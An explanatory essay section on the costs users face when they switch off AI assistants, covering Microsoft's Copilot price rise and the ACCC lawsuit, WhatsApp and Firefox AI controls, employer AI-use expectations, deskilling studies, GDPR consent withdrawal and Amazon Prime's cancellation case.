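When a company shuts down a companion chatbot, users can't prevent it, but they can still have some say in how it happens. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that China's draft rules required providers to handle shutdowns transparently and responsibly. In practice, that could mean giving users several weeks' notice by email, a copy of their chats and the character's description, and access until the announced date.

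## What it costs a user to switch the assistant off

A user who gets past a companion's plea to stay has usually lost only a minute. Users who switch off other assistants can lose money, useful features or a good performance review. The fifth test, which rules out penalties, covers these losses. It doesn't cover lost skill, because skill belongs to the user, not the service. But someone who can no longer do a task alone may find an assistant as hard to give up as someone who faces a higher bill.

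### The price of Microsoft 365 without Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices, which existing subscribers would pay from their next renewal. It extended the change to other countries in January 2025.

| Plan, per year | Without Copilot ("Classic") | With Copilot | Difference |
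|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | A$50 |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | A$40 |
| Personal, UK | £59.99 | £84.99 | £25 |
| Family, UK | £79.99 | £104.99 | £25 |

The Classic plans let existing subscribers keep their old features at the old price. Microsoft didn't mention these plans in the two emails and the blog post announcing the increase to Australians. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million people into thinking they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes one subscriber who had paid A$109 in April 2024. Microsoft emailed the subscriber in January 2025 to announce the new price, and again on 13 April to warn that it would charge A$159 unless the subscriber cancelled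 at least two days before 19 April, which left four days to act.

To find the Classic plan, a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. Someone who wanted to keep Word without Copilot therefore had to begin cancelling the subscription that included Word. People who depended on the programs had good reason not to try this. The regulator learned of the plan partly from consumers who had gone through the cancellation pages.

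If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the higher price for one year, they would have spent A$108 million to A$135 million more. The real loss is smaller, because some wanted Copilot and others found the cheaper plan or left. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it can use 30 percent of the company's turnover during the breach instead of three times the benefit.

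Ten days after the ACCC filed its case, Microsoft (2025) apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who received its email and switched to Classic by 31 December 2025. The refund covered the price difference from the first renewal after 30 November 2024. A Personal subscriber who paid A$16 a month instead of A$11 would have got back A$60 after twelve payments. The refund process had faults from the first day, according to *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* (Willing, 2025).

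Even the refunded subscribers didn't fully regain what they had before. The Classic plan receives security updates but may not receive new features, and subscribers must keep automatic billing on to stay on it. The plan suits people who only want to refuse the assistant, but anyone who pauses the whole subscription for a few months might be unable to return at the old price.

Microsoft admits that its emails and blog post left out the Classic plans. According to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), it argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing and that Copilot was one more improvement. It calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary and inferior product for people who were already leaving. It also argues that the emails told people how to manage their subscriptions, and that a blog post and support article in January 2025 did mention Classic.

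Maddocks, an Australian law firm, doubts these arguments will succeed. Courts there look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary consumer, and an email that sets out the choices but omits the cheapest one can mislead even if the company reveals it elsewhere. The argument about constant improvement explains why Microsoft added Copilot, but not why it didn't tell customers about the cheaper alternative. From January 2025, Microsoft also let users turn Copilot off, but the price depends on the plan, so turning it off would not by itself have lowered the bill.

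The court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis on 20 July 2026. By then, Italy's competition authority had opened its own investigation into the price rise and the quiet addition of Copilot, as Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026) reports. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened another in July. The CMA has reached no conclusion, but it can decide by itself whether Microsoft broke consumer law and fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

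### Built-in assistants in WhatsApp and Firefox

Some products have no version without the assistant, not even a paid one. Medina (2026), in *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, confirmed in late November that WhatsApp has no option to remove Meta AI. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, adds that the app's search function runs on Meta AI, so people search for old messages in the same bar that starts a conversation with the assistant.

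Users can still limit what the assistant receives. It sees the messages they send to it or share by mentioning it, but their other private messages stay encrypted between sender and recipient, according to El Litoral's *Meta Business Agent en WhatsApp*. Users can send /reset-ai to ask Meta to delete its copy of a conversation with the assistant, and they can archive or delete the chat itself. Someone who ignores Meta AI therefore loses little privacy if their friends also ignore it.

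If a friend mentions Meta AI in a shared WhatsApp chat, Meta can use that part of the conversation, for instance to train its models. heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* explains that a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy prevents this by blocking the assistant. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that the setting is off by default and applies to one chat at a time. It also stops everyone in the chat from exporting it. A family that wants to keep Meta AI out of its group therefore loses a way to save its own messages, although blocking the assistant and exporting a chat have no obvious technical connection.

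Desktop Firefox has had a single switch called "Block AI enhancements" since version 148, released on 24 February 2026. It covers page translation, suggested descriptions for images in PDFs, suggested names and tabs for tab groups, summaries in link previews, and the sidebar that opens chatbots such as Claude or ChatGPT. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains that blocking a feature also removes any AI model that feature had downloaded.

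| | WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy | Firefox's "Block AI enhancements" |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | One chat | The whole desktop browser |
| What it disables | Use of Meta AI by anyone in the chat | Generative AI features that Firefox supplies, and pop-ups promoting them |
| What continues | The Meta AI button, AI in search and in other chats | Older machine learning that ranks or personalises, AI on websites, extensions that use outside AI services |
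| What happens to anything new | A new chat starts without the setting | New AI features start blocked |
| What the user also loses | Exporting the chat | Nothing unrelated to AI |

The switch in Firefox that blocks the chatbot also blocks translation, which may surprise someone who only wants to get rid of the chatbot. It also blocks suggested image descriptions, which a person who adds images to PDFs for blind readers may miss. Users can turn individual features back on while the rest remain blocked, so they can refuse the chatbot and keep the others.

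Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* promises that these choices stay in place across updates. New features also start blocked, so a user doesn't have to search the settings after each release, as OpenClaw's users may have to. The promise is Mozilla's own, but users can check it on the AI Controls page after an update. WhatsApp has no app-wide choice to preserve, so users who rely on Advanced Chat Privacy should check each chat.

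A user who blocks the sidebar with the switch can still reach the same chatbot on ChatGPT's website. This limit is reasonable, since few people would want their browser to restrict which websites they can visit.

### When an employer expects AI use

At work, an employer may decide whether an assistant is used, while the employee bears the consequences of stopping. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in a memo that effective use of AI was now a basic expectation and that the company would add questions about it to performance reviews. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture had begun to track how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools, and wanted to see regular use before promoting people to leadership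 roles.

The clearest loss was of jobs at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its chief executive said in an August 2025 interview that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, then fired some who hadn't and had no good reason. Employers' accounts like this one don't show how many workers elsewhere have lost a promotion or a job for not using AI, or whether those workers also performed worse in other ways.

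Using AI can also harm a worker's reputation. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and they judged AI users that way themselves. An employee who switches the assistant off may therefore gain respect from colleagues but lose credit in a system that counts log-ins.

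How much a user loses by switching the assistant off depends more on what their employer measures than on whether it encourages AI. If the employer judges finished work, the user loses only the assistant's help. But when the employer counts log-ins, someone who does equally good work without the assistant still gets a lower score, and a month's pause looks like a month of poor performance.

### Skills after relying on an assistant

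The best-known evidence that experts may lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

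That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the result. But the study compared detection rates over time and didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors also kept using the software for other examinations, so the study doesn't show whether their detection rate would recover after a complete break.

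Randomized experiments give stronger evidence of cause, but they concern people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised mathematics. One group had only its usual materials, another had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

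| Group | Practice score, relative to no AI | Exam score without AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. They scored well in practice but had learned little, which became clear only when they lost access. The version that gave hints largely prevented this harm, so at least part of the loss depends on how the assistant works.

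Adults can fail to learn in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The difference of 0.74 standard deviations is fairly large, but with only 52 participants the estimate is imprecise. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write everything. The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

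None of these studies followed people who gave up a personal assistant. Someone who has delegated their mail for a year can probably still write an email, but they may have more trouble remembering which airline account holds their bookings or which bills need paying by hand. Before a break, the assistant could write a short guide to these details, but a guide wouldn't help with skills that need practice, such as reading an X-ray or solving an equation.

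### Withdrawing consent without detriment

European data protection law distinguishes some fair losses from unfair ones. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Recital 42, part of the law's explanatory introduction, adds that consent isn't freely given if a person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, illustrates this with two examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. In the first, a lifestyle app asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need to work. When a user withdraws consent, the app only partly works. The Board counts this as detriment, so the consent was never valid. In the second, a fashion retailer uses a customer's shopping history, with consent, to personalise discounts.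 When the customer withdraws consent, the retailer goes back to sending general discounts. The Board doesn't count this as detriment, because the customer loses only the benefit the data made possible.

Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, which makes it similar to the retailer's case. A user who withdraws consent can expect to lose personalised answers, since Gemini can't tailor an answer to chats it isn't allowed to use. If Google also made Gemini slower for that user or limited the number of questions they could ask, the case would be more like the lifestyle app's.

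The protection applies only where a company relies on consent, and companies often rely on a contract or their legitimate interests instead. It also concerns the use of personal data, so it doesn't give Australian or European users a right to Word at last year's price. EU consumer law comes closer to giving them one. Under Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, a consumer can end the contract free of charge if a company changes a digital service in a way that noticeably harms their use of it. The company can avoid this by letting the consumer keep the service without the change at no extra cost, which is roughly what the Classic plans did for the people who found them.

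### Cancelling a subscription

The most expensive example of obstructed cancellation is Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and video. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023, accusing it of signing up millions of people without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel. Joining took one or two clicks. According to the complaint, cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options, some of which led out of the process without ending the subscription. Amazon employees called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon simplified it in April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit.

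Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. Refunds were capped at $51 per person. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay.

The six clicks needed to cancel Prime took up time and gave people several chances to give up, without changing the service's price or features. They were mainly an obstacle for people who were busy, confused or easily discouraged, and customers who gave up continued to pay every month. An assistant's maker could use a cancellation page to discourage users in the same way, even if the assistant's stop button worked perfectly.

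The FTC brought the case under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. The FTC had tried to make this requirement more precise with a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make leaving at least as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC began work on a new rule in early 2026, but the 2010 law remains the main federal protection.

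Some states go further. California's automatic renewal law allows a company to make a retention offer during an online cancellation only if a prominent button for completing the cancellation stays on the screen. This would make an offer like Classic easier to refuse, but the company still wouldn't have to mention the offer to people who hadn't started to cancel.

In the EU, companies that sell to consumers online have had to provide a withdrawal button since 19 June 2026, under Directive 2023/2673. The button helps people use their existing right to withdraw from many online contracts within 14 days. To leave an assistant after that period, users depend mainly on national law, such as the cancellation button that Germany has required since July 2022, and on the EU's general ban on aggressive commercial practices. When authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they can consider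 whether a company imposed burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. The Italian authority is examining whether Microsoft's conduct was aggressive, according to the CMA.

### Separating a penalty from the loss of a useful tool

A company could reply that all of these complaints would apply to any useful product. Someone who stops using a dishwasher has to wash the dishes by hand, and nobody calls that a penalty. Likewise, a user who switches off an assistant that saves them an hour a day will lose that hour. A rule against any loss would require companies to keep providing a product's benefits to people who had chosen not to use it.

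The reply is right about the hour, but not about the A$50. A workable test is whether the loss would remain if the maker or employer did everything it reasonably could to let the person stop without losing anything. If it would, the loss is inherent. If the maker or employer could remove the loss without supplying the assistant, it has added a penalty, even if it didn't mean to.

| What the person loses | Inherent or added | Why |
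|---|---|---|
| Drafts and summaries by Copilot | Inherent | Only the assistant produces them |
| The old price of Word | Added | Microsoft could charge it, and did so on Classic |
| Chat export, when blocking Meta AI in a chat | Added | Saving messages doesn't require an assistant |
| Personalised answers, with memory off | Inherent | They depend on the stored data |
| A promotion, because of too few log-ins | Added | The employer could judge the work itself |
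| Time spent on extra cancellation pages | Added | Amazon could end a subscription without them |

Maintaining a version without the assistant can cost money, because engineers have to test and repair both versions. A company could fairly pass on that cost if it explained it. That cost can't justify Microsoft's extra charge, though, because its version without the assistant was the cheaper one. A company also doesn't have to sell an old product for ever. Microsoft could retire Classic after fair notice, as long as it didn't hide Classic while people could still choose it.

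Discounts are harder to classify. Suppose an assistant costs €20 a month, or €15 for users who leave its memory on. The company could call the €5 difference a reward for sharing data, and a user who turned memory off could call it a fine. Since both descriptions fit the same prices, a better test is whether the user pays more than before. Someone who has always paid €20 and declines a new discount keeps the same standing, but someone whose bill rises from €15 to €20 because they paused memory for August does not. The company could avoid this by leaving the price unchanged during a pause of reasonable length.

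People who delegate a task inevitably lose some practice, but the Turkish experiment suggests that a maker can reduce the harm to their skills by designing the assistant to teach as well as answer. An assistant that gives direct answers isn't necessarily a trap, since most people who ask for a train time just want the time. The case for calling it one is stronger when someone uses the assistant to learn, or when others depend on their ability to work without it. A hospital that introduces detection software could schedule regular examinations without it and track each doctor's results, to detect any loss of skill before the software fails.
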